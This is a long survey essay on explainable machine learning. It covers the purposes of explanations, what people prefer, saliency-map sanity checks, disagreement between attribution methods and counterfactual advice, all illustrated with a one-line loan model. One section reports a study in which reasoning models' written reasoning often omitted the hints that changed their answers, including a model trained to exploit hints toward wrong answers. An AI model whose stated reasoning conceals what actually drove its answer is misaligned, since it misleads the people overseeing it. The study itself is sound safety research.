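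To choose a method, one works out what the person needs to know to reach the goal, then finds a method that would supply it. Drawing on later work, Buchholz thinks counterfactuals suit an applicant who wants to contest a refusal but not one who wants to qualify by changing her circumstances, because they ignore how one change causes others. For instance, an applicant who took a new job to raise her income would have spent less time with her employer, which a model might count against her.

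This claim seems too sweeping. If the bank still uses the one-line model, an applicant who gets a high income and a clean record will get the loan. Counterfactuals are risky advice when the features affect one another, and a bank could measure that risk by following up with applicants who acted on the advice.

Buchholz notes that several methods will usually be suitable, and his principle doesn't rank them. To rank them, a bank would need a precisely stated goal and measurements, such as Guo and colleagues' estimates of how much an explanation could improve decisions. Buchholz complains that neither the EU's data protection regulation nor its draft AI Act stated a precise goal for the transparency it required.

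### One medical model and three purposes

*Explanatory pragmatism* (Nyrup and Robinson, 2022) defines explainability relative to a purpose. A system is explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give the audience the information it needs to draw the inferences the purpose requires. For example, someone who says he understands his fridge may mean only that he can keep food fresh in it. If the fridge breaks and he says Jill understands it, he means that she can repair it.

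On this definition, the people discussing the explanation choose its purpose, which doesn't have to be anything the audience wants. Two people who disagree about whether a system is explainable may therefore be disagreeing about what patients or applicants should be able to do.

Their main case is a model that predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness after a brain injury will recover within twelve months. Researchers built it for patients at a military hospital in Beijing. It uses brain scans and a few clinical details. In tests on new data, some of it from another city, it was right in 88% of cases. It correctly predicted seven of eight recoveries among patients whom doctors had scored below the legal threshold for withdrawing life support.

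The model's developers had good grounds for calling it interpretable. It is a linear formula with nine inputs, which represent things neuroscientists recognise, such as activity in well-defined brain areas. Earlier studies had linked some of these areas to consciousness. Nyrup and Robinson agree that the model is highly explainable for the purpose of further research, because scientists can easily compare its correlations with published results.

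A doctor deciding whether to adopt the model at a new hospital, with different patients, needs to know whether the same correlations will hold there. Some of these correlations involve the default mode network, a group of brain regions, and neuroscientists still disagree about how to interpret its activity. Childhood poverty, depression, antidepressants and experience of meditation can affect it. If many of the new patients take antidepressants, the predictions may be wrong for them, and nobody knows enough neuroscience to say. For this purpose the model is only partly explainable, even though anyone can read the formula.

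A doctor at the bedside has to combine the prediction with other evidence. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a blood test for an enzyme that correlates with recovery. To use invented numbers, suppose that half of patients recover, that a favourable prediction is four times as common among those who recover as among those who don't, and that a positive blood test is three times as common. If the two results are independent among patients with the same outcome, a patient with both has a 92% chance of recovery (odds of 12 to 1). But if the enzyme is only a by-product of the brain activity that the model already measures, the blood test may add nothing, leaving the chance at 80%. To judge which figure is closer, the doctor needs some knowledge of biology that isn't in the formula. Nyrup and Robinson think she also needs practical experience with the model.

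The case shows a limit to Rudin's advice that organisations should use interpretable models. This model is already interpretable, but the doctors lack knowledge of the brain and of their patients.

### Measuring what people can do

Experiments can test an explanation against its purpose only if someone specifies what the explanation should enable people to do. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose defining understanding by such abilities. They distinguish six: recognising what an output means, assessing whether it is adequate, predicting outputs, intervening to change them, explaining how the system works, and designing such a system. The later ones are usually harder to acquire, though someone may be able to explain a system without knowing enough about its field to assess its outputs.

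They apply this to software that ranks job applicants. April, a rejected applicant, wants to know whether the decision was fair, so she has to be able to assess whether a protected characteristic influenced it. An auditor has to assess the system's overall results and predict whether they will stay fair. If the results are unfair, a developer has to be able to intervene.

Researchers have tested most of these abilities. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, asked participants to choose between equally accurate classifiers that relied on different strategies, and to improve a classifier after seeing LIME's explanations. Other experimenters asked people to predict a decision tree's output or work out which values to change to get a different output. Speith and colleagues know of no experiment on designing, which is usually too hard for participants.

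Separating the abilities helps researchers avoid testing the wrong one. In the apartment-price experiment, transparency helped people predict the model's output but didn't help them notice its mistakes. A bank that wants its officers to catch errors should therefore test whether they do. Some purposes, however, have little to do with abilities. For example, Babic and colleagues think that giving someone a justification shows respect, which no test of April's abilities would detect.

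### Three explanations of the refused loan

The one-line model approves applicants who have both a high income and a clean record, or who live in postcode A. If the bank chose explanations by purpose, it might give these:

| Recipient | Purpose | Explanation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk officer | Decide when to overrule the model | The whole rule, with repayment figures for borrowers who qualified by each route | Does she overrule more of the model's mistakes? |
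| Applicant | Get a loan next time | "Get a high income and a clean record", with advice on how | Do more refused applicants later qualify? |
| Regulator | Find out whether addresses affect decisions | Results for pairs of applicants who differ only in postcode | Can examiners tell this model from one that ignores postcodes? |

The explanations are not interchangeable. The advice to the applicant omits the postcode, so it would be useless to the regulator. The regulator's pairs would not help the risk officer judge whether people in postcode A repay their loans. In this example, the whole rule is short enough to give to everybody, but a bank couldn't do that with a model that has thousands of inputs.

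The table also assumes that the applicant wants to qualify. An applicant who wants to contest the refusal would need to know about the postcode and the bank's reasons for using it. The bank might prefer not to count contesting the refusal among her purposes.

### Who chooses the purpose

Critics can object that these accounts leave others to answer the hard question of which purposes an explanation should serve. A bank could decide that letters to refused applicants should reduce complaints, and then find by experiment which letter does this best. Buchholz says only what people ought to do given their ends. Nyrup and Robinson are deliberately neutral about which purposes matter. Suppose that relatives ask why a system predicts that a coma patient will not recover, and that the only purpose of the explanation is to help them form a coherent story about the illness, true or not. Nyrup and Robinson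 accept that if the relatives believe in astrology, information about the stars would be a good explanation.

Nyrup and Robinson reply that people almost never have only this purpose, since the relatives presumably want a story that is at least partly true. A doctor who offered them astrology would have to defend ignoring truth, and medical ethics generally requires doctors to be truthful. Critics could criticize the doctor's purpose, which seems a stronger objection than denying that astrology can ever count as an explanation. Likewise, a bank that had to write down "reduce complaints" as its purpose would find that purpose hard to defend.

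This is a good reply if the bank has to disclose its purpose to someone who can object. But the definition doesn't require disclosure, and a bank could announce that its letters help applicants understand decisions while choosing the letters that draw the fewest complaints. Ruling this out takes a further principle, such as Vredenburgh's right to explanation or Pamuk's demand that officials publicly defend their aims. So the combined view needs a normative theory to supply its purposes. Experiments can still affect what the bank should do. For example, if no explanation helps applicants find mistakes in their files, the bank might do better to have a person check the files.

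### Explaining a model by its beliefs and goals

Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, asks how much explanation is needed for one purpose, assessing whether a decision is justified. Researchers want explanations to be complete (setting out all the system's workings), realistic (faithful to how it computes its predictions) and interpretable (making sense to the person concerned). A short linear formula can meet all three aims, but a complete and realistic account of a large neural network would contain millions of calculations that nobody could follow. Critics such as Rudin object to interpretable explanations that aren't backed by a complete and realistic one, but Zerilli thinks this backing often isn't needed to assess a decision.

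Zerilli relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. Predicting what a chess computer will do from its physics or its code takes enormous effort. It is much easier to treat the computer as a rational agent that knows the rules and wants to win, rank the legal moves, and expect one of the best few. Zerilli doesn't claim that machines literally have beliefs and desires, only that something in them can play the same role when people predict and interpret what they do.

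He has two main arguments that such an explanation is often enough. One is that a machine that takes over an official's job should, by default, meet the standards that apply to officials. If a council bans tall buildings, people judge whether the ban was justified by asking what the council believed it would achieve and why it wanted that, not by scanning the councillors' brains. Human brains are no easier to read than neural networks, so it would be odd to demand much more of the networks.

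The other argument, which doesn't depend on the comparison with humans, is that people can grasp an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals because it is brief, and can check it because it predicts behaviour. If certain factors produced a decision, someone who knows them should be able to predict the same decision in a replay. Prediction alone isn't enough, because a perfect simulation of the system would predict everything it does without helping anyone understand why.

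Zerilli says the predictions should be at least as accurate as those people could make from the reasons human officials give, though he admits this may be impossible to measure. He expects machines to do no worse, because he assumes they have no hidden motives. That assumption concerns supervised classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to make one kind of prediction, and may not hold for other kinds of AI.

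His clearest example comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who used LIME to show that a model distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The explanation "It believes that snow indicates a wolf" covers very little of what is true about the network, but it is enough to reject the classification. Similarly, if a risk tool treated a prisoner's Hispanic heritage as a sign of criminality, the prisoner could challenge the score without learning anything more about the tool. A reviewer also has to know the field, such as sentencing or lending, to judge whether the reasons are good.

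Zerilli accepts that people sometimes need a deeper explanation:

- The available explanation doesn't predict the system's behaviour reliably.
- The system is so simple that it hardly makes decisions at all. The bank's one-line rule probably belongs here, so the bank should disclose all of it.
- The model relies on a correlation that nobody can interpret. One system linked asthma to recovery from pneumonia, probably because doctors treat asthmatics more aggressively. Other correlations have no known cause, and then even a detailed account of the model may not show whether a decision was justified.
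- Engineers have to repair, control or improve the system.

His requirement of accurate prediction is weaker than it looks, because the more accurate of two explanations can leave out the feature that a regulator would be most likely to object to. Suppose that one in ten of the bank's applicants lives in postcode A, and that the four combinations of income and payment record are equally common inside and outside it. Someone explains that the model believes people with a high income and a clean record will repay, and aims to lend to people who will. This explanation is brief and sounds like a human reason. It doesn't mention the postcode, but it predicts 92.5% of the decisions correctly, because it is right about everyone outside postcode A and a quarter of the people inside it. An explanation that mentions only the postcode gets 77.5% right.

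Zerilli could answer that an explanation should also predict decisions about unfamiliar cases. If the test gave equal weight to all eight kinds of applicant, the same explanation would correctly predict the decisions for only five. But for a large model, the testers have to choose which cases to include, and to do that they need some idea of what would make a decision unjustified.

Zerilli also discusses explanations that predict well but name the wrong feature. For example, a model might use criminal history and age, which both correlate with race, while the explanation cites race. Zerilli calls this somewhat misleading but still valuable, because it draws attention to a real pattern in the scores. A prisoner who accused the model of using race as an input would be mistaken, but perhaps right about the model's effects.

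## Whether an explanation that people accept must be true of the model

Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant, "We turned you down because you have missed payments." She would probably find this natural, and it might lead her to pay her bills on time. But it misrepresents the model. Her income is also too low, so a clean record alone would not have got her the loan, and the model approves people in postcode A however many payments they have missed. The bank could instead write, "Your application did not meet our lending criteria," which would be true of the model but would not tell her why she was refused.

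Researchers can therefore measure whether people like an explanation, whether it helps them do something, and whether it is faithful to the model. The positions differ on how much faithfulness matters once people like an explanation or it helps them.

### What people favour in an explanation

Much of the research on what people like draws on psychology. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things, because he thought most designers of explainable systems relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He concentrated on everyday explanations of particular events and drew four main conclusions:

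- People want to know why one thing happened rather than another, even if they mention only the first. The applicant may be asking why the bank refused her rather than approved her, or why it refused her and approved her neighbour.
- They expect one or two causes, not a complete list, and certain biases affect which causes they pick.
- They find statistics unsatisfying without a cause. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam won't be content to hear that most students got about 50%.
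- Explaining is a social activity, so what a person says depends on what they think the listener already believes.

Several experiments in Miller's survey concern how people pick causes. In one, participants read about a Mr Bianchi, who came home late to find his wife unconscious, and she later died. Heavy traffic, other accidents and a stop at a bar had delayed him. When the researchers asked which event they would undo, participants overwhelmingly chose the stop at the bar, the only one he had intended. In another, participants were more likely to name an action as a cause if they thought it inappropriate, such as stopping for a burger. People also favour unusual conditions as causes. They say the space shuttle Challenger exploded because of faulty seals, and don't mention the oxygen in the atmosphere, which is there at every launch.

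A missed payment is fairly unusual, largely under the applicant's control, and a breach of a norm, while living outside postcode A is none of these. If the bank chose its explanation to resemble the ones people give each other, it would probably cite the missed payments, even though postcode is the only feature that could have reversed the decision on its own.

People can follow the structure of a situation more closely when they know what it is. Miller describes a formal measure, proposed by Chockler and Halpern, that gives a cause a degree of responsibility equal to

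$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

where $N$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the cause made the difference. For the refused applicant, postcode already makes the difference, so its responsibility is 1. Income would make the difference only if her payment record changed first, so it gets 1/2, and so does the payment record. Researchers tested the measure with a game in which teams won or lost according to how accurately their members counted triangles. It predicted how much responsibility participants gave each player better than a simpler counterfactual model did. But those players presumably understood how their team won or lost, whereas the applicant doesn't know the bank's rule.

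Miller holds that truth matters to people's judgements of explanations, but less than one might expect. A true cause makes a poor explanation if everybody takes it for granted, like the oxygen in a fire. People also prefer explanations that fit their existing beliefs and that give one cause rather than several. Participants who were told that a woman had gained weight and felt tired and sick preferred pregnancy as an explanation to a combination of three separate causes. Miller calls truth a necessary condition for a good explanation, but he counts a statement as meeting this condition if the listener considers it likely. An applicant who can't inspect the model may be unable to tell whether a likely explanation is true.

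More recent experiments suggest that no single style of explanation is always popular. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) analysed responses from 698 people in the United States. Each read one of six scenarios about an AI system's decision and ranked six explanations of it. In the loan scenario, the complete explanation covered factors ranging from credit score to sex and marital status, while the counterfactual mentioned only a job and a higher income. Others compared the applicant with a successful customer, a similar customer whom the bank had also refused, or her own earlier, successful application.

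Across all the scenarios, participants ranked the complete explanation highest for trust, usefulness and every other quality, although they found its important information harder to pick out. They liked the complete explanation less for the refused loan, where they most often favoured the counterfactual and the comparison with a successful customer. Miller's view that people want contrasts therefore fits only some of the decisions.

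The participants' comments give a stronger reason not to choose explanations by popularity. About one in five justified their rankings by the features that an explanation mentioned. Some people in the loan scenario were sure that income or employment must have decided the outcome, and one wrote, "There is no other reason that matters." Others disliked explanations that mentioned sex, age or marital status because they thought these were irrelevant to the decision. If a bank's model did use marital status, these people would rank a faithful explanation lower, and a bank that wanted a popular explanation would have a reason to leave marital status out.

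In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to explain what a car was doing in short animated driving scenes, and 382 others to rate the explanations. Raters preferred explanations that gave a purpose, such as that the car stopped to obey the law and keep pedestrians safe, to counterfactual ones. They rated explanations higher the more these seemed to concern the car's goals. Believing that the car drove itself did not change how often people referred to mental states.

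Earlier experiments had favoured counterfactuals. In one that Gyevnar and colleagues describe, an algorithm judged whether people were over the alcohol limit for driving, and participants were more satisfied to learn how many units would have kept someone under the limit than to learn what had put them over it. The results may differ because people think of a simple rule as a mechanism and of a car as an agent. The instructions may also explain part of the difference. To get counterfactuals, Gyevnar and colleagues asked writers to describe changes to the scene that would make the car act differently, which isn't quite the same as asking them to explain what it did.

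These results give some support to Zerilli's proposal to explain models by their beliefs and goals, since people evidently find such explanations natural. But he also requires the explanations to predict what the model does, and neither experiment could test that because no working model made the decisions. Ahn and colleagues wrote the loan decision themselves, and Gyevnar and colleagues animated the cars. There was therefore no model for the explanations to describe, faithfully or not.

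### Whether people like the explanations that help them

Popularity would still be a useful measure if people tended to like the explanations that helped them. One way to test this is to compare explanations with an empty, or placebic, one. The idea comes from 1970s work by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, who found that people would accept uninformative reasons for small inconveniences.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports an experiment with chess puzzles. People recruited online practised two tactics with a software assistant, which recommended the right move when they made a mistake. One group received only the recommendation. Another also received placebic explanations, such as "This move is the most advantageous." A third received what the paper calls actionable explanations, which contain information people can reuse, such as "This forks the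 king and rook with your pawn." All three groups then solved test puzzles without help.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) repeated the comparison on a different task with 189 people, 63 in each group. Participants chose the age at which a person or couple should start drawing a US Social Security pension, given their lifespans, marital status and benefit levels. Everyone saw the right answer after each of ten practice cases. A placebic explanation might add only that filing at 70 would bring this person the most money in the long run. The actionable version added that the person had a long lifespan, so it was worth waiting for higher monthly payments. Participants were then tested on ten new cases without explanations.

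| Explanations during practice | Chess test score (higher is better) | Error in pension age, in years (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 0.102 | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 0.129 | 2.52 |

In both experiments, people who had received actionable explanations did significantly better in the test than people who had received placebic ones. The advantage over no explanation is less certain, and it wasn't significant in chess. In the pension task, actionable explanations reduced the average error by about four months, also not a significant difference, but this group earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy.

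However, satisfaction did not differ significantly between the chess groups. This is weak evidence that they were equally satisfied, because only 97 people took the test and the analysis of their scores covers 70 of them. The researchers discarded unfinished, very slow and error-filled attempts. The explanations also temporarily blurred the rest of the screen, which may have annoyed the people who received them.

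The pension experiment provides better evidence, because Shymanski and colleagues tested directly whether the ratings were equivalent. People given placebic explanations were as satisfied with the assistant as people given actionable ones, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, though the result only just reached significance ($p$ = 0.048). A company that measured only satisfaction would have had no reason to replace the empty explanations with useful ones.

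However, only one of the three statements behind that rating was about the assistant's explanations, and the other two were about enjoying interacting with the assistant. Some of the other ratings did correlate with performance. People who said that the practice had prepared them well tended to make smaller errors in the test ($r$ = −0.39), as did people who said that the explanations had given them insight ($r$ = −0.32). Both groups of participants had seen their test errors before they answered, so these ratings may show only that people who do well tend to think they were taught well.

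Shymanski and colleagues also expected any explanation to please people more than none, but found this in neither experiment. Earlier research is mixed. In one study they cite, placebic explanations of a food recommendation raised trust as much as real ones. In another, people who saw meaningful heat maps over images differed significantly in confidence from people who saw meaningless ones. So people aren't satisfied with just any explanation, but their satisfaction is a poor guide to whether they have learned something.

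People also misjudge their own understanding. Psychologists have found that participants lower their ratings of how well they understand a zip or a cylinder lock after trying to explain step by step how it works. In a study that Shymanski and colleagues cite, people who had seen explanations of an AI system's individual decisions also overestimated how well they understood the system, and rated their understanding lower after a test. In one version of the alcohol-limit task, participants were more satisfied with counterfactuals than with plain statements of the cause, but both improved their predictions equally.

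None of this shows whether an explanation has to be faithful, because the placebic explanations in both experiments were true but uninformative. Shymanski and colleagues deliberately left out false explanations, although they say a comparison with them would be valuable. A false explanation that gave useful advice might have done well on both satisfaction and performance.

### How researchers test faithfulness

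Researchers can't establish whether an explanation is faithful by asking people, so they test the explanation method on the model itself. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents an influential test. A saliency map is a feature attribution for images that highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered to a classifier. The test assumes that if a map describes what a model has learned, it should change when the model loses what it has learned.

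A linear model shows why. Suppose the output is

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

and the explanation is the gradient, or how much the output changes with each input. The gradient here is simply $(w_1, w_2)$, so anyone who changes the weights changes the explanation too. For a deep network, which stacks many layers of such weights, the test goes as follows:

1. Take a trained classifier and compute the map for a picture, for example of a bird.
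2. Replace the weights in the top layer with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original, for instance by ranking the pixels by importance and calculating the correlation between the two rankings.

Gradient maps changed, as did maps from GradCAM, a method that uses the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which works like the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that these maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using a model. The method would have drawn much the same outlines of a bird for a network that recognised nothing, even though those outlines look like a sensible explanation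 of why a network recognised the bird.

Visual inspection can be misleading. Maps from two other methods still showed the shape of the bird after several layers were randomized, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original.

Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels in the training data. They trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanations are the same as for the real diagnoses, they don't show how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

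A similar test of the bank's letters could replace the one-line rule with one that approves everyone with a clean record and nobody else. With the all-yes reference applicant, Shapley's rule would then give the payment record the whole share instead of 1/6. Software that always blames missed payments would send the same letter under both rules, so its letter would be accurate under the new rule only by luck.

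*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later argued that the test's results depend on the task. In an ordinary photograph of a bird, the bird may stand out so much that even good maps of very different networks look alike. The paper therefore used networks trained on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the right object and passed the test.

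*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) objects to using the randomisation test to rank methods. A partly random network can keep some of its old behaviour, for instance because some connections skip the random layers, so a faithful map needn't change completely. The rankings also disagreed with those from a test that covers up the regions a map marks as important and measures the effect on the output. The paper concludes that researchers should use randomisation only to pass or fail a method.

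Passing the randomization test doesn't show that an explanation describes the model correctly, because a method that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would pass too. Researchers still use the test to check whether explanations depend on the model at all. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) introduces a method for explaining embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents inputs such as images. The method's maps lost their structure as soon as the first layer was randomized, which is good evidence that they depend on the model.

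Explanations are hard to check because, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* acknowledges, researchers don't generally know what the correct map would be. They would know the correct explanation for the one-line loan rule, and they come close for the images with several objects, because whoever built the task knows which object determines the label. Tests on such artificial cases are the most convincing, but a method that passes them may still fail on a large model trained on ordinary data.

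### Language models that explain their own answers

Language models can explain their own answers fluently, and many now write out their reasoning before they answer. A reader may take this reasoning for a record of how the model reached its conclusion. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this assumption in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*.

Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When adding the hint switched a model's answer to the hinted one, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, it did in 25% of cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. They also trained a model in settings where it could earn rewards by following hints to wrong answers. The model learned to follow the hints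 on more than 99% of questions, but in most of the settings its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

The method is like rerunning the bank's model with a different postcode. It shows what changed the answer without the need to read the network's internal calculations. The reasoning that left out the hint may have been partly true, since some of the considerations in it may also have affected the answer. But it omitted the one that changed the answer, as the bank's letter about missed payments does.

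Both models are old, so these percentages shouldn't be taken as rates for current systems. The test also concerns hints that a model can easily use without writing about them. When a problem is too hard to solve without written steps, the steps may reveal more. Still, the experiment shows that a detailed and sensible account of a decision can leave out what decided it, and a reader who only checks whether the argument makes sense can't detect the omission.

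### When an unfaithful explanation might be acceptable

Someone who chooses explanations by measured performance has no reason in principle to reject an unfaithful one. If loan officers make better decisions with a simplified or even false account of the model, that account is better by this standard. In the study of deceptive hotel reviews, highlighting random words helped people almost as much as highlighting the words LIME had picked.

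An average score can hide the cases where a false explanation does harm. For example, an officer whose account of the bank's model leaves out the postcode would look well informed in an experiment with few applicants from postcode A.

A better experiment would use a model whose rule the researchers know. They could give one group no explanation, a second a placebic one, a third a faithful one, and a fourth one that is plausible but unfaithful. They could then test every group on ordinary cases and on unusual cases where the unfaithful explanation predicts the wrong result. If the group with the unfaithful explanation did as well on both as the group with the faithful one, a defender of measurement could reasonably stop asking for faithfulness. If it did worse on the unusual cases, which seems more likely, faithfulness should be one of the required tests, because a bank can't foresee every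 unusual applicant.

Vredenburgh tolerates rough explanations when the stakes are low enough, but a false account of what decided a case could lead someone to correct the wrong entry in their file. An experiment could plant errors in fictional applicants' files and compare how many people find them when given a rough explanation and when given the exact rule. If the rough explanation worked equally well, Vredenburgh would have grounds to accept it in more serious cases. If it misled many people and the bank had nothing better to offer, her principles might forbid using the model. Lazar would be harder to persuade, because citizens who believe a false account of a system can't tell whether its use is legitimate, even if the account helps them get what they want.

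Babic and colleagues can accept less knowledge of the model without accepting falsehood, because a justification isn't meant to report what produced the decision. Their view would be hard to defend if justifications regularly concealed bad grounds. To test this, researchers could plant an improper ground in some models and ask reviewers to find it. Some reviewers would receive justifications and approval rates, and others would receive a faithful explanation. If the reviewers with justifications missed most of the planted grounds, institutions would need faithful explanations as evidence, even if applicants never received them.

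Some philosophers hold that how true an explanation must be depends on its purpose. A partly false account may be enough for a doctor, as Páez allows, but not for an engineer who has to repair the model. Zerilli's view is the most difficult case, because he sees some value even in an explanation that names the wrong feature, provided it predicts well. One could test this view by giving people such an explanation and asking them to judge the decision. If they often condemned a decision for a reason that didn't apply to it, accurate prediction would not be enough, and Zerilli would also have to require that the explanation name the feature that made the difference.

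## Whether measurement alone can choose between explanations

A bank that ruled out every unfaithful explanation of its refusal would still have several left. "Live in postcode A" and the Shapley shares, for example, are both true of the one-line model. Defenders of measurement would test the remaining explanations and keep the one that performs best. Critics answer that someone must first decide what counts as best, and that this is often a moral or political decision.

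### Six measures of one disagreement

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of the 25, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the numbers directly, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities. Instead, they compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome.

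Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them compare the $k$ most important features in two explanations:

- feature agreement is the fraction that appear in both lists;
- sign agreement is the fraction that appear in both with the same sign;
- rank agreement is the fraction that appear in both at the same position;
- signed rank agreement is the fraction that match in both position and sign.

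The other two measures apply to any set of features the user picks. Rank correlation compares how the two explanations order the whole set, and pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

Suppose, to invent an example, that two methods explain the same loan refusal like this:

| Position | One method | Another method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed payments (against the loan) | Missed payments (for the loan) |
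| 2 | Income (against) | Debt (against) |
| 3 | Debt (against) | Income (against) |

Agreement between the two explanations ranges from complete to none, depending on the measure. Feature agreement is 1, sign agreement and pairwise rank agreement are 2/3, rank correlation is 1/2, rank agreement is 1/3, and signed rank agreement is 0. A developer who wants a list of features to investigate could use either explanation. The difference is serious for the applicant, because one explanation implies that her missed payments helped her.

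Krishna and colleagues then applied six attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on four datasets. One model, a neural network, predicted criminal risk scores from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for several defendants, so features that one method ranked near the top tended to be near the bottom for the other. In news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. For photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and SHAP, which scored whole regions of the picture, but 0.001 between two gradient methods that scored single pixels.

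In a separate study, 25 researchers and engineers saw pairs of explanations from the criminal-risk network and said which they would rely on when the two disagreed. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recent it was. In another third, participants said the explanation matched their intuition. Matching intuition is a poor way to choose, since one purpose of explaining a model is to discover that it relies on something unexpected.

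Fourteen participants said they had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of deciding, and two suggested measuring fidelity. The paper's much-quoted figure of 86% for people who used arbitrary heuristics or did not know what to do therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people. It is weak evidence of how common this was in 2022, and weaker evidence of practice now.

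### What later work has settled

Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that many feature attribution methods compute different quantities, so we should not expect them to agree. This explains much of the disagreement between them. Sarpong and Commey advise researchers to check, before reporting a disagreement, that both methods explain the same output, divide the input into the same features, use the same reference and treat missing features alike. Researchers should also check that neither result is a poor approximation.

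The refused loan supports this. The Shapley shares and the linear surrogate both rank postcode first. But the two Shapley calculations with different reference applicants give different top features, since postcode gets 2/3 in one and zero in the other.

The bank can know why the numbers differ and still not know which to send. Using the reference applicant from outside postcode A hides the feature that a discrimination lawyer would look for. Sarpong and Commey think asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers.

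Some disagreement between explanations comes from the model. In experiments on 24 datasets, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that models with identical predictive behaviour could get very different attributions, mostly when the models were of different types, such as decision trees and linear models. A bank could therefore change what it tells applicants by swapping one model for another, without changing its decisions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, offers a machine-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If the proof is correct, someone has to decide which property to give up.

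Researchers have also tried to reduce the disagreement. *GRANITE* (2026) splits the possible inputs into regions within which the methods give more consistent answers. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model itself so that different methods agree about it. But *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) warns that methods that agree can all be wrong. For example, two methods could agree because both left out a postcode that the model relied on.

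*XALIGN* (2026) recounts the opposite view, that disagreement between explanations gives useful insight into a model. It would in the loan example, because an auditor who saw the postcode's share disappear when only the reference applicant's address changed would have good reason to look at how the model uses addresses.

### Faithfulness tests that disagree

If several explanations remain, the bank may not be able to choose between them by measuring which is most faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that established tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

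Two tests apply to explanations that name a set of features. The sufficiency test keeps only the named features and checks whether the model still gives the same result. The comprehensiveness test removes the named features and checks whether the result changes. To see how the tests can conflict, suppose a bank approves anyone with a high income and a clean record, and anyone in postcode A with a savings account. A customer who has all four features gets a loan and asks why.

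| Explanation of the approval | Keep only these features | Remove these features |
|---|---|---|
| High income and clean record | Approved, so it passes | Approved through savings and postcode, so it fails |
| High income and postcode A | Refused, so it fails | Refused, so it passes |

The sufficiency test favours the explanation that gives a complete route to the loan, while the comprehensiveness test favours the one that names a necessary part of each route. Both explanations accurately describe how the bank's rule applies to the applicant, and which is better depends on what she wants to know.

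Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete standard. Anyone who applies it has to decide what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. In their view, these decisions rest partly on institutional and normative reasons, so the choice of test is not neutral.

*XAI-Units* (2025) notes that researchers rarely know the true attributions, so most measures can only compare methods with one another. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that, in tests that delete or insert parts of an input, even the ranking of methods is highly sensitive to what researchers put in place of the deleted parts.

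### Choosing which counterfactual to send

Counterfactuals avoid the problem of dividing responsibility, but there are usually many of them and the bank has to select a few. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, identify four assumptions behind the idea that a short list of features will help the applicant:

- a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do;
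- the training data alone can show how large a change in one feature is compared with a change in another;
- the lender can ignore the rest of the applicant's life;
- the model will stay the same, the applicant's chances improve steadily as a feature moves in the recommended direction, and the only possible results are yes and no.

An invented scoring rule shows how the first of these can fail. A lender gives one point for every $1,000 of income and eight points for every year in the current job, and approves anyone with at least 58 points. An applicant who earns $34,000 and has been in her job for two years has 50. Two correct counterfactuals are "earn $8,000 more" and "stay in your job for another year". If she follows the income advice by taking a new job that pays $10,000 more, she loses her 16 points for time in the job and drops to 44. If she stays in her job and gets a $4,000 raise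 after six months, she reaches 58 with half the increase specified in the first counterfactual.

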